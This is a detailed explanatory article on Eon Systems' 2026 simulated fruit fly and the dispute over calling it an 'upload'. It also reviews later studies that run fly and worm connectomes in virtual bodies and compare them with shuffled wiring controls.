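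Lappalainen and colleagues combined two image volumes from Janelia, FIB-25 and FIB-19. FIB-25 covers seven columns of the medulla, the second main layer of the optic lobe. A column is a repeating unit of cells that corresponds to one facet of the eye. FIB-19 covers a larger part of the optic lobe and provides more detail on the inputs to T4 and T5, the neurons that detect the direction of motion. The researchers had data on 702 neurons from FIB-25 and 1,099 from FIB-19.

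*The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (Takemura, Nern and colleagues, 2017) describes a seven-column volume that matches FIB-25. It measures about 40 by 40 by 80 micrometres and contains more than 900 reconstructed neurons. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* describes a volume that matches FIB-19. This volume came from the right optic lobe of a six-day-old female and measures 153 by 85 by 180 micrometres. The FAFB images came from a different fly, which was seven days old, so Eon's system includes wiring from at least two flies.

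Both volumes come from a microscope that shaves the surface of the tissue with an ion beam and images each newly exposed layer. For the larger volume, the researchers merged 2-nanometre layers into voxels measuring 8 nanometres in every direction. FAFB's voxels are finer across the slice but 40 nanometres deep. Equal resolution in all directions makes it easier to follow a thin branch that runs sideways, but these datasets cover only part of an optic lobe.

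Lappalainen and colleagues modeled a whole field of view by working out a typical wiring pattern and repeating it across 721 columns. The model therefore has about 25 neurons for every neuron in the data, and all cells of the same type have the same pattern of connections. This approximation is sensible because the optic lobe is very regular, but it means the model does not describe any individual fly's visual system.

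The neurons in the visual model do not spike. For neuron i, the voltage V_i changes according to this equation:

τ × dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + Σ_j [α × σ × N × f(V_j)] + e_i

The time constant τ and resting voltage V_rest are the same for all neurons of a type. N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σ is their sign, and α is the strength of one synapse between neurons of their types. The function f sets negative voltages to zero, and e_i is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive.

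The wiring data fix N, and σ comes mainly from measurements of gene activity. Training sets the 734 free parameters, which are 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants and 604 synapse strengths. There are 65 voltages and time constants for 64 cell types because the model splits one large type into two parts. Ten synapses from the cell type Mi1 onto a T4 neuron are always twice as strong as five, but five synapses from another type, Tm3, may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1. In the 2024 brain model, by contrast, every synapse has the same strength.

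Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how much the wiring data reduced the number of unknown values in the network. If any neuron could contact any other, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion. Repeating one pattern across the eye reduces that to about 3 million. Limiting each neuron to nearby columns, and to pairs of cell types known to connect, leaves about 55,000. Using synapse counts to set the relative strengths of connections reduces that to 734.

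The researchers trained the network on 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. For every frame, a second, smaller network used the simulated activity to estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image. This smaller network received only the activity at one moment, so it could not detect motion unless the visual model had already done so.

Training produced 50 versions of the model with the same wiring but different parameter values. In real flies, the neuron T4c responds to upward motion. Some versions reproduced this, others preferred downward motion, and the rest showed no preference. The correct group had only a slightly lower average task error, at 5.297, than the downward group at 5.316 and the group with no preference at 5.357. The wiring and the task together therefore did not determine which direction T4c responds to. Anyone who uses one of these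 versions to steer a virtual fly has to choose it carefully, and Eon does not say in its post which one it used.

EPFL had already connected NeuroMechFly to the visual model in 2024 and used it to simulate one fly chasing another. Eon added a step that passes the visual model's activity to the corresponding neurons in the 2024 brain model. The activity has to be converted, because the visual model produces graded voltages in arbitrary units and the brain model uses spikes. Some signals could also be counted twice, because the brain model has its own connections between these visual neurons. A T4 neuron, for example, could receive the same signal once from the visual model and again through FlyWire's wiring.

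The two models also differ in how photoreceptors affect the neurons they contact. Photoreceptors mainly inhibit those neurons in the visual model, as in living flies, but excite them in the 2024 brain model. If Eon activates the photoreceptors in the brain model, it will probably excite neurons that should be inhibited.

None of this is likely to have changed the video much, because Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" and says it does not substantially influence behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that the fly uses its visual motion pathways to navigate. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, adds that the glowing neural activity on the right of the video comes from the visual model, which would mean that most of the activity viewers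 saw had little effect on the fly.

### The dispute over "upload"

The critics and Eon mostly agree about how the system works but disagree about whether to call such a system an "upload", a word that usually implies that a computer has taken over the workings of a particular animal's brain.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon not to use the word without very good evidence. Mindplex quotes him as calling this his "most important (unheeded) advice". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Hayworth, who helped develop the imaging method behind the optic lobe volume, expects scientists to upload a fly eventually, but only after years of measuring how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. In his view, Eon tried to take credit for that future achievement. Anders Sandberg, also an adviser, was more positive and looked forward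 to seeing what works and what doesn't.

The Carboncopies Foundation objects that the body can hide the brain model's mistakes. NeuroMechFly's controllers already handle walking and balance, so they may turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step. The foundation suggests that even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. The arena may also hide mistakes if the fly has only one sensible action at any moment, such as grooming when dusty or eating when touching food.

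This is a strong objection to using the video as evidence, although the foundation did not test it by running Eon's system with random signals. It applies more to how the fly moves than to where it goes. Controllers can make any turn look natural, but they can't turn the fly towards food unless some part of the system has information about where the food is. In Eon's fly, that information passes through the brain model, but the hand-set rules on either side of the model could account for most of the steering. The Carboncopies Foundation calls the behaviours "hard-coded routines", while Eon says the controllers learned by imitation. In either case, the brain model selects the movements but does not produce them.

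The Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by its internal activity as well as by whether the fly reaches its food. For example, they could check whether the simulated neurons track the fly's heading as real ones do, or whether the fly's responses change with its internal state. Eon's fly would fail the second test because, according to the company's post, it largely lacks hunger, arousal and other internal states. The foundation also asks whether an upload carries an individual's memories. FlyWire's synapse counts may preserve traces of what the imaged fly had learned, but nobody recorded that fly's behaviour for comparison.

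Scientists interviewed by The Verge made related points. Shahab Bakhtiari, who studies neuroscience and AI at the University of Montreal, wanted a technical report with enough detail, including the code, for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, a co-author of the 2024 study, said Eon had "under-delivered". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's whole brain, and that its model lacked transmitters and the strengths of connections. His criticism of the model is partly unfair, because it includes predicted transmitters and connection strengths estimated from synapse counts, though nobody measured either in the imaged fly.

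The philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, would drop the phrase "uploaded animal" because Eon is aiming to emulate only the animal's brain. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said that Eon had at best uploaded part of the fly's mind, and therefore part of the fly.

Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked him about these criticisms. He said he does not think of uploading as "a binary concept" and described different levels of it. He said much more work is needed to reach the level people might want for themselves. He also compared the fly to a minimum viable product, the start-up term for the simplest working version of a product.

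A scale of levels could be useful if each level came with a test. Without tests, "upload" covers too much. The 2024 brain model already had the same wiring, signs and neurons, so it would have been a partial upload more than a year before Eon gave it a body. The visual model would also qualify, even though its wiring is a repeated average and its 734 free parameters were set by training.

It is also hard to say which animal Eon uploaded. The brain's wiring comes from one female, some of the visual wiring from another, and the body's shape from a scan of a third fly. The 1.8-millisecond delay at every synapse comes from larvae. Combining data this way is normal in modelling, but it makes "a real uploaded animal" a poor description of the result.

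Andregg also told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. But Eon's post describes smell as something the team could add by activating the right neurons, and it says that vision hardly affects behaviour. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer experience from a simulation of a conscious system. This objection would apply even to a perfect simulation.

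The technical post is much more careful than the announcements. In it, Eon acknowledges that its model neurons are simplified, that learning and hormonal changes are largely absent, and that it models only a few behaviours. The company also says readers should not take the results as proof that "structure alone is sufficient" to recover everything a fly does. It describes the virtual fly as a platform for research and demonstrations. That description leaves little to dispute, and critics of the word "upload" rely largely on facts that Eon itself published.

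### What Eon has released since

When Eon made its announcement, The Decoder noted that the company had published code for the brain model but not for the new part, the connection to the body. The connection code would show the multipliers, the rules for choosing between behaviours and the version of the visual model. Other researchers could also use it to test whether the fly still finds its food when the wiring is replaced with a scrambled copy.

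In the technical post, Eon promised a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, and said it would ask others to comment on it. Such a framework could provide the tests that Andregg's levels lack. As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have published the framework, the code for the virtual fly or a scientific paper about it.

Other groups have continued the argument without that code. Two weeks after the announcement, researchers reported that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter. In September, the release of a male fly's connectome prompted many demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we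 have not uploaded flies". The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others.

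## Tests since March 2026 of what the wiring contributes

Since Eon's demonstration, several groups have run connectomes in virtual bodies and compared them with scrambled copies. The measured wiring carries some specific signals, such as the one from sugar to the proboscis and the one that makes a leg resist a push. It has not produced coordinated six-legged walking or stable flight without engineered controllers. The tests also show that viewers can easily credit the wiring with behaviour that comes from the parts around it. A worm's connectome can make a virtual fly walk, and one simulated fly found odours mainly because of a hand-written steering rule.

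### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a preprint named after the virtual animal it describes. They joined the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

The worm's network has 302 neurons, modeled with graded signals because most worm neurons do not spike. As in the 2024 brain model, synapse counts set the strength of each connection and transmitters set its sign. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The researchers fed these readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, so a signal about a knee might enter a neuron that detects chemicals. An artificial neural network called a decoder turned the activity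 of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints.

The researchers trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the virtual joints followed the recorded movements of real flies. The virtual fly then walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons became active in time with the steps, but only because the moving legs sent them rhythmic signals.

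A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Brunton and colleagues therefore conclude that realistic behaviour is poor evidence for a brain model if training has adjusted the link between brain and body. They also argue that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they did not test one.

In the reviews that the journal eLife published with *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, one reviewer asked for that test and for a control with a shuffled connectome. Without these controls, the sphinx shows that the wrong wiring can work but not that the wiring contributes nothing. Two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have been using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. One of them suspected that visual navigation would be harder to get from a worm's connectome than walking, and asked how anyone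 could have recognised the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's connectome instead.

The sphinx is only partly comparable to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components. But Eon Systems says that its walking controllers had learned by imitation and that its engineers set the links from the brain model by hand. If that description is complete, the controllers were not trained to work with the brain model's signals, unlike the sphinx's decoder, which was trained to work with the worm's.

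Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, partly accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A trained controller shaped like the fly's connectome

A month before Eon's announcement, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had trained a controller whose structure does come from the fly. Their network, described in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, has one unit for each neuron in FlyWire's map. Signed synapse counts determine how strongly the units influence one another. Training sets almost everything else, including a description of each neuron's properties, the rule that updates all the units, and the layers that connect the network to the body's sensors and joints.

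The network learned to walk, turn and fly by first imitating an existing controller and then improving through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the same training to a rewired connectome, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but not its partners. They also trained a random graph and a standard neural network with more parameters. The table gives the average error in the walking fly's orientation, in degrees.

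| Controller | Straight walking at 2 cm per second | Sharp turn at 3 cm per second |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome with signed synapse counts | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with all connections equal | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Connectome with all connections equal and no individual neuron properties | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Standard neural network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 125.4 |

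The connectome performed best, but part of the comparison is uneven because the rewired network had equal connection strengths, while the full connectome network had signed synapse counts. When the connectome also had equal strengths, its advantage in sharp turns fell by about half. When individual neuron properties were also removed, that advantage almost disappeared, although the connectome remained better at walking straight.

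Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, while the 2024 brain model treats it as inhibitory, so at least one of the two models gives many connections the wrong sign. Training can compensate for such errors. It also has to make up for the missing nerve cord, because the trained output layer turns the activity of the brain's output neurons directly into joint commands.

These results are compatible with the digital sphinx, because a trained interface can produce walking with unsuitable wiring even if some wiring makes the task easier to learn. The comparison with rewired networks is evidence that the fly's wiring is useful to a learning program, but it does not show that the units behave like the neurons they are named after.

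### Two maps that include the nerve cord

A simulation can avoid training an interface if its connectome extends to the motor neurons. Two connectomes now extend that far for a whole adult fly, and both come from flies other than the one in FlyWire.

The female map is called BANC, for "Brain And Nerve Cord". *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how the team cut one fly's nervous system into 7,010 slices and imaged them at about the same resolution as FAFB. Over about three and a half years, 155 proofreaders spent about 39 person-years correcting the tracing. The map has 155,916 neurons, including those that move the legs, wings and proboscis. It is missing the lamina of the optic lobes, which would add about 9,400 neurons. The project has been open to other researchers since July 2023, so when Eon showed its fly, they could already look up leg motor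 neurons in BANC, though not in the fly whose brain Eon used.

BANC's synapse data is less complete than FlyWire's. Only 18% of the detected synapses in BANC have an identified cell on both sides, compared with about 42% in FlyWire.

The male map came out in September 2026, after a decade of work by the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others. Januszewski and Jain count more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, about three times as many synapses as simulations of BANC have used. The two maps come from different animals, but differences in imaging, synapse detection and proofreading probably explain much of the gap.

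In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran the male map on a single programmable chip, using the same type of neuron model. The chip simulates 100 milliseconds of activity in about 87 milliseconds. Ye also showed the network images of handwritten digits and trained a readout of 554 neurons to name them, which it did correctly 87% of the time. This speed would help anyone connecting a simulated nervous system to a robot. But the digit test provides little evidence about flies, because Ye trained the readout and reports no shuffled control.

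### Fifteen known pathways in BANC

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues reported the most detailed test so far of how a whole nervous system behaves without training. They simulated BANC using the 2024 brain model's equations and parameters unchanged. Their network has 172,433 cells, more than BANC's official neuron count, because they kept every cell in the connection list. BANC labels 6,404 of them as glia or other non-neuronal cells, and these make only 0.07% of the synapses.

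Before adding a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was known. In each test, they stimulated one group of neurons and recorded a target, such as MN9 or the leg motor neurons. Under criteria written beforehand, a pathway passed if the target responded as specified and the response largely disappeared in a rewired network, which kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but scrambled its partners. Seven of the 15 passed.

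| Stimulated neurons | Known role in the fly | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar neurons on the proboscis | Extend the proboscis | Pass |
| Bitter neurons, together with sugar | Suppress that response | Pass |
| LPLC2, which detects approaching objects | Triggers escape through the giant fiber | Pass |
| LPLC2 and LC4, another detector of approaching objects | Trigger escape through the giant fiber | Pass |
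| DNa02, a descending neuron | Turns the fly | Pass, but the virtual body would turn the wrong way |
| PFL3, a steering output of the heading circuit | Turns the fly | Pass, but the virtual body would turn the wrong way |
| DNg12, a group of descending neurons | Grooms the front of the body | Pass |
| Giant fiber | Drives the jump muscle | Works only with an added electrical link |
| DNa01, a descending neuron | Turns the fly | Works only with background activity, and from the left |
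| DNp09, a descending neuron | Makes the fly walk or freeze | Reduces leg activity, and only with background activity |
| MDN, a group of descending neurons | Makes the fly walk backwards | Activates leg neurons, but the model cannot show direction |
| Sugar neurons on the legs | Extend the proboscis | Fail |
| LC4 alone | Helps trigger escape | Fail at the planned stimulation rate |
| LC16, a type of visual neuron | Makes the fly retreat | Fail |
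| LC10a, a type of visual neuron | Guides courtship | Fail, because the response survived rewiring |

The bitter result is more convincing because the researchers had predicted the test would fail. The shortest routes from the bitter neurons to MN9 are mostly excitatory, yet bitter input cut MN9's response to strong sugar from 1.9 spikes per second to almost zero. Scrambling only the bitter neurons' outgoing connections restored the response.

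The passes for DNa02 and PFL3 are less convincing. To pass, these neurons had to activate the leg motor neurons more strongly on the side where the researchers stimulated them. In the virtual body, stronger activity lengthens the steps on that side and turns the fly away from it, whereas a real fly turns towards the side on which DNa02 is active. The wiring does send a one-sided signal, but only five of the seven passes have the right effect.

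Minnick and colleagues found that whether a pathway activated its target largely tracked the share of the target's input synapses it supplies. LPLC2 supplies 6.5% of the giant fiber's input synapses and made it fire about 45 times per second. LC4 supplies 2.2% and had an effect when it fired 80 times per second, but not at 40. Seven pathways that supply 0.03% or less all failed. The researchers conclude that a pathway works if it supplies about 2% or more.

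The exact boundary is uncertain because almost no tests fell between 0.03% and 2%. It would also shift if the synaptic weight changed. The rule is probably most useful for spotting pathways that are unlikely to work in this kind of model, such as the one from the leg sugar neurons, which supplies 0.02% of MN9's input.

### Failures that point to missing physiology

Some of the failures have known causes. The giant fiber fails because the model lacks its gap junctions with the jump muscle's motor neuron. BANC records only 13 chemical synapses between the two, counting both sides of the body, which is too few to make the motor neuron respond in the model. The researchers added an artificial connection on each side to represent the gap junction. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was as strong as 104 synapses, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fiber spike.

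These numbers fit the model's equations, in which about 162 synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire. A link worth 208 synapses can do this with one spike, while a link worth 104 needs several spikes in quick succession. The 2% rule is only approximate because the equations depend on the number of active synapses and how often they fire, not on their share of the total. The researchers tried a link worth 52 synapses, which would be roughly 4% of the motor neuron's input, and it was not enough.

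Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, simulated both BANC and the male map and had to make the same repair, adding an artificial electrical link. With the link, the jump motor neuron in each network fired 0.2 milliseconds after the giant fiber, compared with about 0.3 milliseconds in flies.

The steering neurons work partly by reducing ongoing activity, so there must be some for them to reduce. In a walking fly, for example, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side. The 2 Hz background input that reversed the effect of DNa01 also made DNa02 lower the activity of the leg motor neurons on its own side, as it should. The effect narrowly missed the threshold that Minnick and colleagues had set, by 0.004 spikes per second on the left and 0.055 on the right.

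The model differed most from a real fly in its sense of smell. In flies, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. In the model, any odour activated 68% of them, and the most strongly activated cells were nearly the same for two different odours. The activity also continued after the odour was gone.

The cause was a loop in the antennal lobe, where projection neurons and a group of 105 local neurons excite each other. In real flies, much of the excitation from these local neurons passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition limits its spread. The model lacks the electrical synapses and treats all of the local neurons' chemical synapses as fully excitatory, so the loop sustains itself. Reducing the output of these 105 neurons to 15% of its original strength lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6%.

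In the model, the APL neuron excited the Kenyon cells instead of inhibiting them, which made the problem worse but was not the main cause. The neuron releases GABA, but the transmitter software predicted acetylcholine. Correcting the sign reduced the share of active cells only from 68% to 42%, and correcting every other neuron whose transmitter researchers had verified gave no further improvement.

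Muñoz Arias independently reached a similar conclusion. With the published wiring unchanged, an odour started self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 BANC neurons. Muñoz Arias corrected the APL neuron's sign and removed all of the excitatory local neurons' chemical output within the antennal lobe. Two separate programs needed nearly the same repair, which suggests that the problem comes from this way of reading the connectome, not from a programming mistake.

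### Finding odours with a hand-written rule

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, the virtual body that Eon also used. Every 50 milliseconds, the program converts odours and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, runs the network, and uses the activity of six groups of leg motor neurons to set how far each leg swings. A controller supplies the stepping rhythm.

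The researchers placed 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas and ran 20 virtual flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions. The intact network reached 95% of the sources on average. A rewired network reached 18%, and one without its mushroom body reached 11%. When they replayed an intact fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with the senses disconnected, the body reached 2%.

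This is weaker evidence than it looks that the measured wiring can navigate, because the network does not compute which way to turn. A rule written by the researchers compares the odour on the two sides of the head and slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly towards the source. The network supplies one number, v, which determines whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour and how sharply it turns.

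To calculate v, the program counts spikes in the mushroom body's output neurons. It subtracts the spikes of those that promote avoidance from the spikes of those that promote approach, and divides the result by a constant. When v is positive, the rule multiplies the swing of the legs on the stronger-smelling side by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

|e| runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the difference in odour between the two sides. A difference of only 0.2% gives |e| = 0.76. The intact network had an average v of 1.41. With these values the formula gives 0.14, which the program raises to its minimum of 0.3, so the fly turns sharply. The rewired network had a v of 0.11, which gives 0.93, so its legs swing almost equally and it barely turns.

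The rewired network therefore fails because it produces a small v. In the intact network, the mushroom body's output neurons fired almost the same average number of spikes in all 180 runs, between 153.7 and 154.9 per 50 milliseconds, so a constant v might have worked as well. Minnick and colleagues tested this in a smaller arena by fixing v at 1.44. The fly without a mushroom body then reached all three sources, and the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55.

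They acknowledge that, because of the rule, their comparison tests whether the wiring supplies a strong approach signal, not whether it computes a turn. They consider the replay test independent of the rule because it holds the leg commands fixed and removes only the feedback. The replay test shows that this fly needs its senses to navigate. It does not show that the feedback has to pass through the connectome, because information about direction can travel from the odour sensors to the legs through the rule.

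Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system from its description and ran the missing controls. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources, compared with 30.25 for the original, but the differences between networks were similar. The table shows the average number of sources reached with BANC.

| Condition | Intact network | Shuffled network | No mushroom body |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as described | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
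| Odour rule switched off | 1.9 | – | – |
| v fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk, even though its network still produced the full approach signal. With v fixed, the wiring made almost no difference. For the male map, Muñoz Arias scaled v separately for each network, so shuffled networks could keep a large v. They reached more sources than the intact network (23.6 against 19.7).

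These controls show that BANC's measured wiring passes a strong signal from the smell neurons to the mushroom body's output, and that rewiring destroys this signal. But the navigation comes from the odour rule. The behaviour in Eon's simulation could likewise come from its hand-set interface rather than the wiring. Muñoz Arias also built a version without an odour rule, which steered only through descending neurons. It reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with the male map, but replaying its movements without feedback did about as well.

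### Learning to avoid an odour

Training could change the same network's response to an odour. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that imitates the effect of dopamine in living flies. Whenever they switched on a simulated punishment signal, the rule weakened the synapses of active Kenyon cells, across 8,377 connections onto the mushroom body's output neurons.

Six training sessions of six seconds each lowered v from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the odour source before training and none did afterwards. The hand-written rule again produced the turn, because it slows the legs on the opposite side when v is negative.

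However, the unmodified network had not learned to link the odour with punishment. When the researchers gave the punishment without the odour, v fell almost as far, to −0.29, and the flies still avoided the odour. Most Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the rule weakened their synapses whether or not an odour was present.

The result changed when the researchers used the network with the weakened antennal lobe synapses. Punishment paired with the odour lowered v to −0.53, and none of the 20 flies reached the source. Punishment alone left v at 1.38, and all 20 reached it. In this version, training with one odour also affected similar odours more than different ones, as it does in real flies.

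This is a good demonstration of how the mushroom body's wiring could support learning, but it depended on the researchers weakening one class of synapse, supplying the punishment signal from outside and deciding which output neurons count as approach or avoidance. When they instead used the total activity of all the output neurons, 19 of 20 flies still reached the odour after the same training.

### How exact the wiring needs to be

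Muñoz Arias also tested how much of the wiring a function needs, using some gentler shuffles than the one Shiu and colleagues applied to the 2024 brain model. One swapped partners only among neurons of the same cell type, and another kept every connection but redistributed each neuron's synapse counts among its partners.

The feeding response depended on the cell types and synapse counts, but not on each neuron's exact partners. At the strongest sugar input, MN9 fired 20 times per second in BANC and 51 times in the male map. It fired nearly as often or more often when shuffling swapped neurons' partners within their cell types. It fell silent or nearly silent when shuffling swapped partners more widely or redistributed the synapse counts.

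This fits the comparison between FlyWire and the hemibrain, in which strong links between cell types recurred. It also means that the feeding circuit does not depend on the exact connections of the fly that researchers imaged. Reproducing feeding is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has captured an individual animal.

The firing rates, however, differed tenfold. Minnick and colleagues got only 1.9 spikes per second from MN9 with the same animal's map, neuron model and synaptic weight. Their network had about 15% fewer synapses, and the two programs may have stimulated different sets of sugar neurons, but neither study tests whether either factor explains the difference. Such a large difference between two versions of one fly's wiring suggests that the data release and how the data are prepared can matter as much as the choice of neuron model.

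In both studies, simulated sugar on the legs does not activate MN9, although real flies extend the proboscis when they taste sugar with their feet. Muñoz Arias traced the problem to the longer route from the legs. Signals from the proboscis reach MN9 in two steps, while signals from the legs take three or four and carry excitation 20 to 500 times weaker. Eon's demonstration avoids this problem by activating taste neurons in the brain directly, but a version with a nerve cord and the same neuron model would probably have to solve it.

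### Reflexes without coordinated walking

The nerve cord did add one reliable behaviour. When something pushes a fly's leg joint, sensors in the leg activate the motor neurons for the muscles that resist the push. Muñoz Arias reproduced this reflex with both maps by connecting simulated leg sensors and motor neurons to the joints.

The reflex also persisted after large changes to the body. Muñoz Arias replaced the simple actuators with springs, model muscles and electric motors, testing 20 arrangements with each map. The reflex persisted in all 20 with the male map and in 19 with BANC. In most of the tests, it weakened or disappeared when the wiring was shuffled, even if neurons kept the right types of partner. Unlike the odour navigation, this behaviour depends on connections inside the nerve cord and uses no trained decoder or steering rule between the network and the joint. Muñoz Arias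 still had to choose how strongly the sensors respond, and the reflex disappeared when their maximum firing rate was halved.

Walking was much less successful. Neither network could hold the body upright, and the fly tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. The front legs often alternated correctly, but the six legs never coordinated. The leg circuits rarely produced a rhythm until Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with graded ones, using a model that Pugliese and colleagues had published earlier in 2026. The choice of neuron model can therefore determine whether the same wiring produces a walking rhythm.

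The results for flight were similar. Signals from the networks could power and steer the wings, but a freely flying body tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. It flew stably only with a controller that other researchers had trained. Signals from the connectome could then make this controller turn or climb, much as Eon's brain model directs its walking controllers.

Muñoz Arias suggests three reasons for the lack of coordination: synapse counts may be poor estimates of connection strength, the models lack most gap junctions and neuromodulation, and the virtual body may not move like a real one. In free flight, for example, the virtual body's rotation stopped about four times faster than a real fly's. One cannot tell from the study which of these reasons matters most.

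The two maps also produced some different behaviours. An approaching disc triggered a take-off signal in the male network but never in BANC. The female's escape circuit probably works, because Minnick and colleagues could activate BANC's giant fiber by stimulating LPLC2 directly. But BANC's visual system is incomplete, so the image may not reach the LPLC2 neurons properly. Another difference seems to come from the wiring. Signals from the halteres, the small organs that sense rotation in flight, strongly activated the wing-power neurons in the male network but hardly did so in BANC, where the connecting paths are 4 to 20 times weaker. With one animal of each sex, nobody can yet say whether this is a sex difference, an individual difference or a reconstruction error.

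Muñoz Arias cites two other 2026 simulations of whole nervous systems. Amandeep ran both maps in a walking body and compared them with networks shuffled at several levels. Aldunate Rodríguez listed which behaviours do and do not emerge from the male map. Both kept the body's actuators fixed, as Minnick and colleagues did, so they could not test whether a behaviour would persist if the muscles changed.
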